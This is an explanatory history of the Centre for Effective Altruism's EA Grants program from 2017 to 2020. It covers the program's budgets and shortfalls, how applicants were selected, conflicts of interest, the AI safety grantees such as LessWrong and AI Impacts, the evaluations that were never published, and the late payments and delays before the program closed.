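# EA Grants (2017–2020) and its AI safety grantees

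## What EA Grants was and how much money it gave

EA Grants gave small grants to individuals and start-up projects. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity with offices in Oxford and Berkeley, opened the program in June 2017 and stopped considering new grants in April 2020, as it announced in *Brief update on EA Grants*. CEA gave roughly $1.5 million in a little over fifty known grants. Some of this money went to people working on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

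Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. CEA supports the movement by running conferences and an online forum and by advising local groups. It had 21 staff at the end of 2017. Its best guess at that time was that work to improve the long-term future was likely to help others most (*CEA's 2017 review and 2018 plans*, 2017).

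Two other organizations come up throughout the program's history. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a large foundation that supplied about two-thirds of CEA's money, according to *CEA's 2019 Annual Review*. EA Funds is a donation platform that CEA launched early in 2017. Donors give to a fund for a particular cause, and the fund's managers choose who gets the money. CEA first described this arrangement in *Introducing the EA Funds*. One of the four original funds, the Long-Term Future Fund, pays for AI safety and other work on risks to humanity's future.

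In 2017, few organizations employed anyone to work on AI safety. People who wanted to enter the field often had to take months away from a job or degree to study machine learning or write up a research idea, while living on savings or a small stipend.

### The gap CEA wanted to fill

The Centre for Effective Altruism argued in its September 2017 report on the first round that foundations like Open Philanthropy rarely notice individuals and very small organizations, and that small donors lack the time and expertise to compare many small projects.

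An Open Philanthropy employee guessed that the foundation spent between 13 and 75 hours on each grant, and CEA estimated that the foundation gave away about £20,000 per hour of staff work overall. The average grant in CEA's first round was about £17,000. Even at 13 hours per grant, the foundation would have given away only about £1,300 per hour on grants of that size, roughly a fifteenth of its usual rate.

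Small donors needed about as much time to evaluate a project, but had less money to give. Kerry Vaughan of CEA, who took over EA Grants in the autumn of 2017, had explained in the comments on CEA's EA Funds post that people giving $10,000 or less had rarely funded new projects, because judging them takes a lot of time and finding good ones takes a network of referrals. In Vaughan's experience, the private donors who did this best had budgets in the hundreds of thousands of dollars or the low millions.

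### EA Ventures, the predecessor

CEA had tried to close this gap once before. In 2015 it launched EA Ventures, which had no money of its own to give. *Announcing Effective Altruism Ventures* described the project as a test of whether just signalling that funding was available would lead people to start new organizations. Applicants went through an evaluation, and staff introduced the successful ones to a network of donors, who could each decline to fund them.

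By June 2015, EA Ventures had received over 70 applications and funded one project, a policy group in Washington that raised $19,000. Raising the money took longer than the team had expected, and most of the team was busy organizing a conference. One donor listed on the front page of the EA Ventures website wrote in to ask why they hadn't heard about the fundraising. By the end of 2015, around $100,000 had been distributed through the project. A later commenter on the launch post knew of only two grants, the $19,000 and a contribution to computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's AI safety work.

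Vaughan, who had run EA Ventures, gave three reasons for closing it: fewer exciting projects than expected, less interest from donors than expected, and better uses for the staff's time. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the team's June 2015 report that both the number and the quality of applications had exceeded expectations. A donor who had followed the project broadly agreed with Vaughan, and added that the most promising charity EA Ventures had found was one the donor already supported.

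That last remark also weakens the case for EA Grants, because if good projects find money through friends, the funding gap is smaller than CEA supposed. CEA's estimate after the 2017 round suggests there was still some gap. It estimated that about a quarter of the projects it funded would not have happened without the program. The rest would have gone ahead, but the people behind them would have had less time for the work while they looked for other funders, took paid work or went into debt.

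EA Grants did follow one lesson from EA Ventures, which was to have the money before opening. At a panel on failed projects, a speaker told anyone planning to give out grants that "you need to have that money in your bank account first".

### The terms of June 2017

In *Announcing Effective Altruism Grants* (Dalton, 2017), CEA offered applicants up to £100,000 each (about $130,000) and capped its total for the year at £500,000 (about $650,000). A small grant might be £10,000 over three months. Grants could last from a month to several years, and CEA could renew them.

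CEA would pay grantees every quarter if they sent an itemized report of the last quarter's spending and a plan for the next. Disappointing early results would not by themselves end a grant, because CEA was taking what Open Philanthropy calls a hits-based approach, in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. CEA would not act as the grantees' employer or take responsibility for them.

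Every grant also had to further CEA's charitable objects, the purposes for which a UK charity may legally spend its money. If CEA could not fund a promising application, it could show it to other donors with the applicant's permission. It passed 11 candidates to Open Philanthropy, and CEA's totals don't include any money Open Philanthropy gave them.

Living costs were the main expense for anyone hoping to spend half a year on independent research. Dalton invited applicants to request them, but said CEA would probably refer such requests to its partners instead of paying them itself. CEA seems to have paid them anyway. Its September report listed low salaries as one of the program's advantages, since most people had asked for a living wage at or below what a nonprofit employee earns.

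The ceiling hardly changed when CEA reopened the program to the public in 2018 and expected to commit less than $130,000 per project. In *Update on CEA's EA Grants Program* (2019), Nicole Ross wrote that grants were usually under $60,000. She had joined CEA in December 2018 as the first person to run EA Grants full time.

### Planned and actual sums

CEA held open application rounds in summer 2017 and autumn 2018. Between them, it held a referral round only for people who received the application form through CEA's trusted contacts. From 2019 on, CEA made a few grants without inviting new applications.

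| Round | Planned | Grants | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public round, summer 2017 | Up to £500,000 (about $650,000) | 21 or 22 | £369,924 allocated (about $480,000), the rest in reserve |
| Referral round, 2018 | About £2 million (about $2.6 million) for the whole of 2018 | 22 | About $850,000 |
| Public round, September to October 2018 | Part of the same £2 million | Not announced | Not announced |
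| 2019 to early 2020 | A share of $3.7 million, with Community Building Grants | 11 | About $150,000 by November 2019; $199,862 in all |
| **Total** | | **54 or 55 known** | **About $1.5 million** |

The known sums add up to $1.53 million. For scale, EA Funds gave out $9.8 million through its four main funds in 2019 alone.

CEA documented the 2017 round best, but even there its figures disagree. In September 2017 it reported selecting 22 candidates, and in December it reported funding 21 projects. Someone may have withdrawn, or two people may have shared a project, but CEA did not explain the difference. The amounts of money differ more. CEA allocated £369,924 and kept back the other £130,076 for grantees who performed well, but *EA Grants applications are now open* (2018) says that CEA "distributed around £500,000" in that round.

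CEA may have paid out the reserve by then, which would raise the first round to about $650,000 and the whole program to about $1.7 million. But it is at least as likely that CEA was citing the budget instead of the amount it had paid. It had done this in the September 2017 report, which listed "£500,000 disseminated" among the program's costs a few paragraphs after giving the lower figure. CEA also claimed in that report to have given £600 per hour of staff work, which is correct only if the full £500,000 is divided by the 840 hours it expected to spend. Since there is no sign of second payments, £369,924 is the safer figure.

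A commenter on the report pointed out that 65% of the first round's money had gone to building the EA community, 33% (about £122,000) to the long-term future, and 1% each to global health and animal welfare.

The total for the autumn 2018 round is missing. A forum user asked Ross for it in January 2020, but her reply did not include a figure. The table's last row may already include some or all of that money, because CEA had scheduled the round's final decisions for early December 2018 and Ross's count of 11 grants starts that month. She wrote that some of those grants went to applications that had been pending for a long time. As of November 2019, her 11 grants came to about $150,000, but CEA's annual review reported 11 grants worth almost $50,000 more. The two counts may cover slightly different months.

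### How far CEA fell short

CEA had announced a budget of around £2 million for 2018, four times the previous year's cap and equal to $2.6 million at the exchange rate in the launch terms. The referral round gave out $850,000, about a third of that budget, leaving a shortfall of $1.75 million. Grants from the autumn round would reduce the shortfall, though probably not by much if they are among Ross's 11.

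The £2 million was a rough figure. A former head of EA Grants had written "I'm not taking that number too seriously" in a comment that a forum user later quoted to Ross. The former head explained that CEA would want to fund more than in 2017 but had already taken many of the easy opportunities, and that it could raise more money if more projects deserved it.

CEA was short of staff, not of projects worth funding. It wrote in September 2018 that it had lacked the people to process the applications it expected, and had chosen to put staff time into retreats and Community Building Grants, a new program that pays organizers of local EA groups. The 2017 round had taken about 800 hours of work. At the same rate, giving out £2 million would have taken 3,200 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person, and nobody worked on EA Grants full time until December 2018.

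The next year, CEA again spent less than planned. *CEA is fundraising for 2019* (2018) gives a combined budget of $3.7 million for EA Grants and Community Building Grants, without saying how the money would be divided. CEA then spent $874,962 on Community Building Grants in 2019, and $199,862 on EA Grants in 2019 and early 2020. The total was about $1.07 million, some $2.6 million under budget. This time CEA spent less on purpose. By May 2019 it had decided not to raise money for EA Grants that year, and it explained in its annual review that it had made fewer grants in order to repair the program's operations and decide whether to keep it.

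It is less clear whether the shortfall did any harm. The forum user who pressed Ross on the figures argued that CEA's announcements had probably led applicants and donors to overestimate how much money was available for early-stage projects, which contributed to a funding shortage. Ross agreed that CEA had given people a wrong impression, but she doubted that there was a shortage and thought that feedback and support for applicants were scarcer than money. Neither had data on how many good projects went unfunded. CEA received 722 applications in 2017, so demand was high, but it rejected more than half of them at first reading.

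### Who paid

A reader of the launch post asked whether CEA had already raised the money. Dalton replied that it had come from "a large donor given for this purpose", but did not name the donor. Three months later, CEA wrote in its report on the round that Open Philanthropy had found the project compelling enough to fund, so the donor was almost certainly Open Philanthropy.

How the money reached the program is less clear. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism* page lists, among its grants, $2.5 million of general support for 2017 and $2,688,000 for 2018. The first-round money may have been part of the 2017 grant. CEA wrote that it was unsure whether it would have received "the additional money" if EA Grants had not been in its plans, which sounds as if the money was part of a larger request. Dalton's answer sounds more as if it was a separate donation.

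CEA did not name a funder for the referral round. In January 2020 the forum user asked whether Open Philanthropy had also paid for the 2018 rounds, but Ross did not answer that part of the question. She did say that during her time in charge, since December 2018, nearly all the money had come from one anonymous donor, whose identity she did not know.

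## How applicants were chosen

In the summer of 2017, three staff members at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) sorted through 722 applications and chose 22 people to fund. *Effective Altruism Grants project update*, CEA's September 2017 report on the first round, gives the fullest account of how they chose.

CEA staff began by rejecting 413 applications that clearly fell short of the criteria. They scored the other 309 on track record, values and plans, weighting each category by how well they thought it predicted a project's success, and ranked the applicants by their total weighted score. CEA's report doesn't give the weights. The staff then worked down the ranking, discussed applicants they disagreed on, and chose 63 people to interview, which was as many as they thought the budget and two weeks of their time justified.

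Most candidates had three interviews of ten minutes each. Each interviewer focused on one of the three categories and had the most say over that score. When CEA's staff could not evaluate a candidate's skills, they arranged a fourth interview with a technical expert. Candidates the staff already knew well had only one interview. After the interviews, the team adjusted the written scores and went down the new ranking, assigning money until it ran out. The team then changed some amounts based on how much it trusted a score, what the person would do without the grant, what might go wrong, and what extra money would achieve.

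| Stage | Applicants | Share of previous stage | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent an application | 722 | | 100% |
| Survived the first reading | 309 | 43% | 43% |
| Had an interview | 63 | 20% | 8.7% |
| Won a grant | 22 | 35% | 3.0% |

Some of the 11 applicants CEA passed to Open Philanthropy may not have had an interview, because CEA also passed along written applications it felt unable to judge.

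Even if all 63 candidates had three interviews, these would have taken about 32 of the more than 700 hours CEA spent on the round. Much therefore depended on the written form, which had a strict character limit. CEA thought multi-page proposals would take applicants and evaluators too much time for grants of this size, and it asked for more information when it was unsure after reading the form. It admitted that projects that are hard to describe briefly were at a disadvantage. Technical research ideas could easily be among them.

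### Commitment before plans

CEA cared more about an applicant's commitment to the principles of effective altruism, which it called value alignment, than about a well-defined project. The term does not refer here to the alignment of AI systems. CEA reasoned that grantees would inevitably have some autonomy, so it wanted people who would keep their work relevant without supervision. Other things being equal, it preferred applicants who had already done good work as volunteers or for other selfless reasons.

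The criteria in the launch post also emphasized commitment to effective altruism. Dalton listed it first, followed by ability and drive, the project plan and the career plan. The career plan was partly a test of commitment too, since assessors would use it to judge how well the applicant understood effective altruism.

This makes some sense for research, where plans may change within the first few months. But commitment is weak evidence that the research will be good, and many applicants proposed studies or charities that CEA's staff felt under-qualified to assess. CEA turned down most of these applicants and referred some to the Open Philanthropy program officer for the field. A strong proposal could fail because nobody at CEA knew the subject well enough to recognize its merit.

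The forum post *Ideas for Improving Funding for Individual EAs, EA Projects, and New EA Organizations* (2018) proposed giving small budgets to people who already know a field and letting them choose the grants. Its author had met someone in AI safety who knew of promising small grants and was considering funding them personally. A commenter was less hopeful, arguing that good grantmakers are scarce everywhere and that being an AI safety researcher doesn't guarantee that someone will make good AI safety grants.

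Another commenter, who worked at the charity EA Netherlands, complained that most of the 700 or so applicants had received a standard rejection email without reasons. Applicants who wanted an explanation had to ask for one. According to this commenter, CEA also faced a legal risk, because a disappointed applicant might sue over an assessor's rough notes. The lack of reasons hurt applicants who then sought money elsewhere, because donors who relied on CEA's decision could not know whether it had found a flaw in a project or had lacked the expertise to judge it. The commenter thought that at least one outside donor had relied too heavily on CEA's decision about EA Netherlands.

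CEA's preference for committed applicants may also have affected which causes got money. When a reader asked why 98% of the funds had gone to community building and the long-term future, CEA answered that it had received fewer strong, "EA-aligned" applications in global development than it expected. It also said it was prioritizing the long-term future at the time and had passed several promising animal welfare applications to Open Philanthropy.

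### No money for degrees

The launch post invited applications to fund master's degrees and PhDs, including tuition fees. CEA gave people only three weeks to apply so that it could process applications before the academic year began, because it saw funding for study as "one of the main use cases". When a commenter who hoped to do a PhD asked whether to attach a research proposal to the CV, CEA said to describe it briefly in the form.

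CEA then concluded that its charitable objects did not allow it to pay for education. It listed this among its mistakes and admitted that its advertisement had not made the risk clear enough. Open Philanthropy, which could pay for degrees, agreed to consider some of the academic applicants. A reader of the September report noticed that CEA was still inviting applications for "Studies (e.g., Masters or PhDs)" on the program's web page.

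CEA could support aspiring AI safety researchers through several months of independent work, but anyone who needed tuition for a doctorate in machine learning had to find another funder. CEA still did not pay tuition in 2018, although it was by then willing to cover related costs, such as living expenses during a useful internship.

### Conflicts of interest

Many of the best applicants were already deeply involved in the EA community, and so were the people assessing them. CEA took this involvement as evidence of commitment and thought it helped people come up with important proposals. The method therefore favored applicants the staff were likely to know. One member of the team was himself an applicant.

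CEA was willing to fund people with ties to its staff, following Open Philanthropy, which accepts some conflicts of interest as part of hits-based giving. It tried to limit the harm from these conflicts. Assessors scored all written applications without seeing names, using a rubric that tied scores to specific features of a person's record and plans instead of general impressions. Staff had to declare any conflicts with finalists, and anyone with a conflict was replaced as interviewer and took no part in the decision.

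Anonymity is hard to maintain in a small community, where a list of past projects may identify someone. Before the deadline, one person asked how to anonymize the publications on a CV, and CEA replied only that applicants should send a two-page resume instead. Anonymity also ended at the interview stage, where applicants the staff knew well had one interviewer instead of three. This saved time, but it meant CEA relied on personal acquaintance once assessors knew who the applicants were.

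Colleagues kept the assessor who had applied out of all discussions of his application, hid his score and ranking from him, and put him through the same evaluation as everyone else. This stopped him from judging himself, but he could still affect his chances by how he scored other applicants. CEA assigned money in rank order, so a low score for a rival could move him up the list. Nothing suggests that he took advantage of this, and anonymous applications would have made it harder to single anyone out. Still, replacing him as an assessor for the whole round would have been safer.

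### What the process cost

By September 2017, CEA had spent about 740 staff hours on the round and expected to spend another 100, mostly on finding mentors for grantees and complying with financial rules. CEA claimed to have granted £600 per staff hour, but the £369,924 it had actually allocated works out to £440 per hour. It estimated that Open Philanthropy granted £20,000 per hour, about 45 times as much.

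The £20,000 figure is more doubtful. CEA got it by assuming that Open Philanthropy would need about 25 hours to give away £500,000. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker objected in the comments that evaluating so many applications, choosing among them and paying out the money would take substantially longer, and that smaller grants do not take proportionally less time. Roxanne, the CEA staff member who wrote the report, replied that she had meant a single grant of about £500,000, because Open Philanthropy would have given larger sums to far fewer recipients. The grantmaker agreed that 25 hours was about right for a single grant of that size.

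Her reply justifies the estimate but makes the comparison much less useful, because it sets one large grant against 22 small ones. A fairer test uses the guess of 13 to 75 hours per grant. At that pace, 22 grants would take 286 to 1,650 hours, and Open Philanthropy would have given away CEA's £369,924 at about £220 to £1,300 per hour. CEA's £440 per hour and 38 hours per grant both fall within these ranges. CEA gave money away slowly because its grants were small, and there is little sign that it was unusually inefficient. It also said that much of the time had gone into setting up the program, and it expected a second round to take a fraction of the hours.

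Without EA Grants, the staff would have written introductory material, improved CEA's events and planned its outreach to academics. CEA valued an average hour of staff time at about $75 (£56), which makes 840 hours worth about £47,000 on top of salaries, or 13 pence for every pound allocated. A colleague thought the hourly value should be at least twice as high because the team was so experienced.

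Roxanne thought the trade was worthwhile, but admitted that she had an incentive to think so. She roughly guessed that CEA had spent 0.42 years of staff time and gained 10 years of work that would not otherwise have happened. Her guess looks optimistic compared with CEA's estimate that only a quarter of the projects depended on the program. A quarter of the 22 grants is five or six projects, and no grant lasted more than a year. If each of these projects had employed one person, they would account for at most six of the 10 years, and the other 16 or so grants would each have had to add about three months. That is possible, especially as some grants paid for more than one person. Even at half her figure, CEA would have gained about 12 years of work for each year of staff time, though this ratio doesn't measure the quality of the work.

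### The two rounds of 2018

To save staff time, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran the next round by referral as a stopgap, sending the application form out through people it trusted. The round produced 22 grants, as many as the year before, and took what CEA called "substantially less staff time", though CEA did not say how many hours.

When CEA reopened public applications that September, it acknowledged two drawbacks of relying on referrals. CEA was less likely to find projects outside its own networks, and some people may never have developed a good project because they didn't know that money was available. Under the referral system, an applicant's connections could also determine whether CEA saw an application at all, whereas in 2017 assessors had read every application without seeing the applicant's name.

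The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, April 2018* (2018) said that applications were open only by referral, but it also invited any reader who seemed a promising candidate, or knew one, to fill in the short form. CEA would then send the better applicants a more detailed form and interview them over Skype. People who followed CEA's news could therefore put themselves forward, which widened the pool, mainly to people already in touch with the organization.

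For the public round that autumn, CEA split the application into a short form for everyone and a long form for only the best 100 applicants. Reference checks, interviews and a final decision followed. CEA made this change because many of the 2017 applications had needed only a brief look, as the project was not in a plausible priority area or the applicant showed no sign of sharing EA values. It also suspected that the old form, despite its character limits, had put good people off.

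In 2017, 309 applications passed the first reading. If as many people applied again, the cap would require CEA to turn away two-thirds of the applications of the kind it had considered further in 2017. CEA expected to reject some plausible candidates this way and planned to ask them to reapply later. It also advised people to apply early, because it would start evaluating before the deadline.

Applicants who reached the long form had to name three references. CEA would send each of them a short survey about their relationship to the applicant, and might telephone them if the decision was close. It planned to spend more time on large requests than on small ones, and to ask three questions about each project:

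- **How valuable is it?** A project could produce a good result, give the applicant useful skills, or teach the community something. CEA's example of the last was an attempt by the group Charity Science to raise money for effective charities by writing grant applications. The attempt fell short of its fundraising goal but showed others what to expect.
- **Does the person suit it?** CEA looked for commitment to effective altruism, drive, good judgment and the ability to work independently, as well as the skills for the particular project.
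- **What happens otherwise?** CEA would consider what the applicant would do without the grant and whether someone else would pay. It might point people who could easily raise money toward other donors.

CEA expected the last question to favor lesser-known people and unusual causes, since they have fewer other sources of funding. That would have offset some of the bias of the referral round. But applicants still had to show commitment to effective altruism, which is easier for people with a history in the community.

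When Ross took over in December 2018, she found that CEA had no well-organized records of who had applied, whose application was still under evaluation, or whom it had approved or rejected. Some people had applied to the wrong program because CEA had never clearly explained which projects belonged with EA Grants and which with EA Funds.

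## The AI safety grantees and what their grants achieved

In September 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism published a list of the people it had funded that summer, with the size, purpose and cause area of each grant. Projects to build the EA community received £241,019 (65%), and work on the long-term future received £120,515 (33%). One animal welfare grant was for £4,710, leaving £3,680 for global health. CEA was prioritizing the long-term future at the time but had not expected such an extreme split.

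AI safety had no category of its own, so its share of the round depends on which grants one counts. Five of the eight long-term future grants had to do with AI. They totaled £66,905, or 18% of the round. The other three paid for research on feeding people after a global catastrophe, on biological risks, and on risk modeling and policy. Two of the community-building grants went toward LessWrong, an online forum about rationality where many AI safety researchers post their work. Including those brings the share to 35%.

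| Recipient | Grant | Purpose | CEA's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Habryka | £58,825 | Rebuilding LessWrong | EA community |
| Amanda Askell | £28,630 | A book on the ethics and risks of AI, with the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves | Long-term future |
| Katja Grace | £18,385 | AI forecasting research at AI Impacts | Long-term future |
| Jade Leung | £8,000 | Independent study of global governance, international cooperation and AI safety | Long-term future |
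| Girish Sastry | £6,180 | Independent study of machine learning for technical AI safety | Long-term future |
| Zac Kenton | £5,710 | Machine learning research at a Montreal institute | Long-term future |
| Ben Pace | £5,150 | Mainly helping to rebuild LessWrong | EA community |
| **Total** | **£130,880** | | |

Very little of the funded AI safety work was technical research. Sastry and Kenton were the only two grantees who planned to work mainly on machine learning, and together they got £11,890, about 3% of the round. Most of the AI safety money paid for a website, a philosophy book and forecasting.

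### LessWrong 2.0

Habryka's grant was the largest of the round. He and a partner planned to improve LessWrong's code, design and moderation, and to persuade its best writers to post on the new site. Pace's grant was mostly for the same project, although he was also considering others, such as workshops in Europe.

A reader of CEA's report thought £60,000 sounded like a lot for revamping a website and asked how CEA had chosen the grants and set the amounts. Another commenter replied that the EA community's forum had taken a couple of months to start, but that LessWrong would need about ten times as much coding, plus more design and moderation. The commenter estimated this would take one person one to two years.

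A member of the LessWrong team gave a higher figure. The old site had used software from Reddit, which had taken at least ten person-years to write. The team was writing its code from scratch and had already spent about one person-year on it. It had built less than half of the planned features, which included a voting system that would give some users' votes more weight. The team also had to interview writers, select content and set new standards for discussion.

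If the team member was right that one to two person-years of work remained, the £58,825 grant covered only part of the cost. It comes to between £29,000 and £59,000 per person-year, which is low pay for a programmer in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the team worked.

The replies justified the price of the website but did not explain why CEA had picked this project over others. This mattered because Habryka had been director of strategy at CEA's American branch. CEA did not publish its reasons for individual grants, so outsiders could not check how well its conflict-of-interest rules had worked in this case.

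The project itself succeeded. The new LessWrong replaced the old site in 2018, and its software later ran the EA Forum and the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research. An anonymous critic who reviewed CEA's programs in 2022 and found fault with most of them agreed that this grant had clearly achieved its goal. LessWrong is still one of the main places where people discuss AI safety.

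It is unclear how much of that CEA can take credit for. In September 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $4.5 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization that runs LessWrong. That is more than fifty times what CEA gave Habryka and Pace together, though Lightcone also had other projects to fund. CEA's money came when the site was unfinished and had less to show other donors, so it may have mattered more than its size suggests. CEA never said whether LessWrong was among the quarter of funded projects that it thought depended on EA Grants.

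### AI Impacts

Katja Grace's grant paid for an additional part-time employee at AI Impacts, a small research group she co-founded to study how and when advanced AI might arrive. AI Impacts worked from the offices of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization in Berkeley. At one point it had three regular staff, so even one more part-time employee would have made a real difference.

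AI Impacts' best-known work came too early for the grant to have helped. According to her personal website, Katja Grace co-wrote one of the most discussed scientific papers of 2017, a survey of machine learning researchers on when they expected AI to outperform humans. AI Impacts was already writing about the results in June 2017, the month EA Grants opened. In November it argued in an article that computing hardware was getting cheaper more slowly than people tend to assume. CEA had agreed to support this kind of research, but there is no record of whether the new employee worked on the article.

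AI Impacts had other funders. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Impacts* page lists an earlier grant of $49,310, about twice as large as CEA's. Open Philanthropy had supported the group since December 2016 and later gave it another $100,000 over two years, according to a copy of the foundation's grant note on Longterm Wiki. In July 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund gave it $75,000.

Open Philanthropy had noticed AI Impacts at least half a year before EA Grants opened, which fits poorly with CEA's argument that large foundations overlook very small organizations. CEA may still have paid for something the foundation would not have covered, but AI Impacts would probably have survived without CEA's help. Grace's website still describes AI Impacts as a long-running project, and *Time* magazine has listed her among the 100 most influential people in AI.

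### Grants to people entering the field

The other four AI grants went to individuals, whose later careers are more striking than anything the grants directly produced. Askell wanted her book to be the basis for graduate courses on AI ethics for computer scientists, but it does not seem to have been published. She later worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, where she helped shape the character of its Claude models. Kenton joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as a safety researcher. Sastry worked on policy at OpenAI, as did Leung, who later moved to the British government's AI Safety Institute.

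If the purpose was to help talented people into AI safety, CEA chose well. Leung, Sastry and Kenton received less than £20,000 between them. Leung and Sastry used their grants to study independently.

It is much harder to show that the grants caused these careers, because people chosen over some 700 other applicants were likely to do well anyway. A few thousand pounds pays for several months of study at most. That could have brought someone into the field a little sooner, or saved them from taking other work in the meantime.

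A better test would compare the grantees with applicants who were narrowly rejected. CEA interviewed 41 people in 2017 whom it did not fund, and could have followed their later careers. If a similar share of them got good AI safety jobs without a grant, the grants probably made little difference. CEA has not published such a comparison.

### Who received money after 2017

CEA never published a list of recipients for the later rounds, which account for roughly two-thirds of the money it is known to have given.

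For the 22 referral grants of 2018, the Centre for Effective Altruism gave five examples without names. One paid for a researcher to move from traditional political science into AI politics and strategy. The other four had no stated connection to AI:

- a productivity coaching project for people in the EA community
- six months of short projects for recent graduates who were deciding which cause to work on
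- support for Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities
- research on the psychology of effective and ineffective altruism

In 2019 an outside analyst tried to identify the people in these descriptions and found likely candidates for most, but not for the political scientist. One of the five examples is an AI grant, but CEA may have picked the examples to show variety, so they are not enough to estimate how much of the $850,000 went to AI safety.

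At least one more grantee is known through a later funder. Jacob Lagerros, an Oxford graduate, had received an EA Grant before the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $27,000 in April 2019. He was building a service that would let existential risk researchers, including those working on AI safety, put questions to skilled forecasters. The analyst guessed that his EA Grant was the one for recent graduates.

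AI Safety Camp may also have received an EA Grant. The camp has aspiring AI safety researchers work in small teams on a research problem. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gave €2,961 to the first camp, held on Gran Canaria in April 2018. This was about a fifth of what the camp raised, but the organizers did not say whether the money came from EA Grants. The organizers of the second camp, in Prague, applied for an EA Grant and asked for donations in case CEA delayed or rejected the application. No public record shows what CEA decided.

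The first camp cost €11,572 and had five teams. Within about a month, one team had won funding to continue its work and another was writing a paper. At least two participants had changed their career plans toward AI safety, and eight others felt more motivated or confident about doing research. These results are encouraging for the price, but the organizers reported them, and many participants were already junior researchers or had already decided to enter the field.

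The camp was still running in 2025. In *funding case ai safety camp 11*, Ariel Gil wrote that the AI Standards Lab, which works on technical standards for AI, had started as a camp project. Gil guessed that finding a full-time job in the field would have taken at least another year without the camp. This reflects well on the camp, but it has little to do with a €2,961 donation made seven years earlier.

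Almost nothing is public about the 11 grants that CEA made from December 2018 on. Ross wrote that she would not have felt confident about two of them if she had not met people at events in Prague and Stockholm. She did not name the recipients or describe their projects.

CEA never explained why it stopped publishing recipients' names, but most likely nobody had the time or the records. Staff sometimes promised grants verbally without entering them in CEA's system. Privacy may also have been a reason. In 2017 a reader pointed out that CEA had listed every recipient as an individual, although some of the money clearly went to organizations. CEA confirmed this but hesitated to name the organizations because it was unsure what privacy concerns that might raise.

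### The missing evaluations

CEA intended to find out what its grants had achieved. When a reader asked about this in 2017, Roxanne described two kinds of evaluation. The simpler one would check whether grantees had done what they set out to do, which CEA needed to know anyway for legal reasons. The more ambitious one would roughly estimate, in numbers, how much good each project had done for the world and for the grantee. But Roxanne was about to leave the program, and she called this "more my recommendation for what to do than a plan".

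Two years later, Ross reported that CEA had not evaluated its grants consistently. Her own first review had found "a mixed track record": some grants seemed quite exciting, some seemed promising, some raised concerns, and some she lacked the information to judge. She did not say how many grants fell into each group, so it is unclear whether most of them went well.

A reader asked which kinds of grants had gone well and which had not. Ross answered that some had led people to start projects with good results, which she thought was a fair outcome given the program's hits-based approach. She also thought that some grants had "created or deepened some risks without having much positive benefit".

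That second remark describes something more serious than an ordinary failure, which loses only the grant money. A harmful project can do damage that far exceeds the grant, and the funder has to subtract that damage from whatever its successful projects achieve.

The risks Ross said she would look into in a more thorough review included the effect on young fields, such as AI safety, the spread of dangerous information, and the way that funding one project changes what other people decide to work on. She did not explain how a grant might damage a young field, but when a field has only a few dozen researchers, one careless project can put off established scientists or send newcomers in an unhelpful direction.

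Her answer is not evidence that any AI safety grant did harm. Ross said that the list was general and did not refer to particular grants. She also did not identify the grants that had worried her, so they could have been in any cause area.

Ross had set up a process for checking on grants while they ran and evaluating them at the end. She was also writing up the grants she had evaluated since joining CEA and promised to post the write-up on the EA Forum and CEA's blog, but it never appeared. This may be because she expected by December 2019 to move on to other work at CEA, and the program closed four months later.

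Outsiders therefore had to judge the 2017 grants for themselves. The anonymous critic of 2022 thought they fitted Ross's description of a mixed record, with LessWrong the clear success. The writer and teacher Duncan Sabien had received £44,120, the third-largest grant of the round, for a program to teach rationality and EA values to 12- to 14-year-olds. He had planned to run it as either a three-week camp or a year-long school course, and the critic could not tell whether it had met its goal.

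This way of judging favors projects that produce something public, such as a website, because only CEA and the grantee would know whether a few months of private study had gone well. The grantees' quarterly reports should have given CEA at least some material for an evaluation.

The critic urged CEA to publish a summary of Ross's internal review, even if it only counted the grants in each of her groups by cause and round. That would have shown whether the AI safety grants did better or worse than the rest, and whether choosing applicants by referral had worked. CEA's leaders told the critic that they evaluated some programs internally but prioritized reporting to their board and funders over publishing the results.

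## Late payments, missed dates and the closure

Until December 2018, CEA staff ran EA Grants alongside other jobs. According to Ross, CEA had not foreseen how many people and what systems it would need to give out money.

At the beginning of 2019, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had 20 staff and ten sizable projects, including three series of events, an online forum and two other grant programs, according to *Mistakes we've made*, its web page listing its errors. CEA also had five chief executives between 2016 and 2019, and its view of which projects to run often changed with them.

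### How a payment came to be a year late

CEA kept poor records and did not document its verbal promises, so it struggled to track whom it owed money and who was still waiting for a decision. It also had no proper system for sending payments. The gaps in its records prolonged its preparations for its independent audit in Britain.

Ross first wrote in her November 2019 post about these problems that some grantees had waited up to six months for their money. After she published it, CEA learned of someone who had waited around a year, and Ross added a correction saying that this had plausibly happened to others. She had missed the case despite having spent most of a year interviewing former staff and grantees and reading the documents from the program's first 18 months. CEA therefore probably could not have said how many people it had paid late, and it never published a number.

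CEA knew of cases in which the delays had contributed to financial or career difficulties. Grants in the first round lasted at most a year. Someone who had asked for living costs during a few months of study could have received the money after the study was due to end. Ross did not identify the people affected, so it is unknown whether any of them worked on AI safety.

Ross apologized on CEA's behalf and wrote that the program had "caused significant harm through delays and poor communication". She spent most of her first year fixing these problems. She created a single set of records and worked with the operations team to speed up payments, and CEA hired a contractor to process grants. By mid-2019 CEA could usually pay within a month, which she considered normal for a grantmaker.

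That month began only when CEA had the grantee's correct bank details, so it excluded the time CEA took to decide. The new system also handled few grants, since Ross made only 11 in her first 11 months.

### The public round that kept moving

In December 2017 CEA said it would take applications throughout 2018 and answer urgent ones quickly. It then gave a series of dates for reopening the program to the public.

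| Date of announcement | What CEA expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2018 | Public applications by the end of the month | Staff were busy with the referral round and Community Building Grants |
| April 2018 | Public applications by the end of June | CEA began looking for a full-time manager in July |
| August 2018 | A relaunch with £2 million and applications at any time | A four-week round opened on 17 September |
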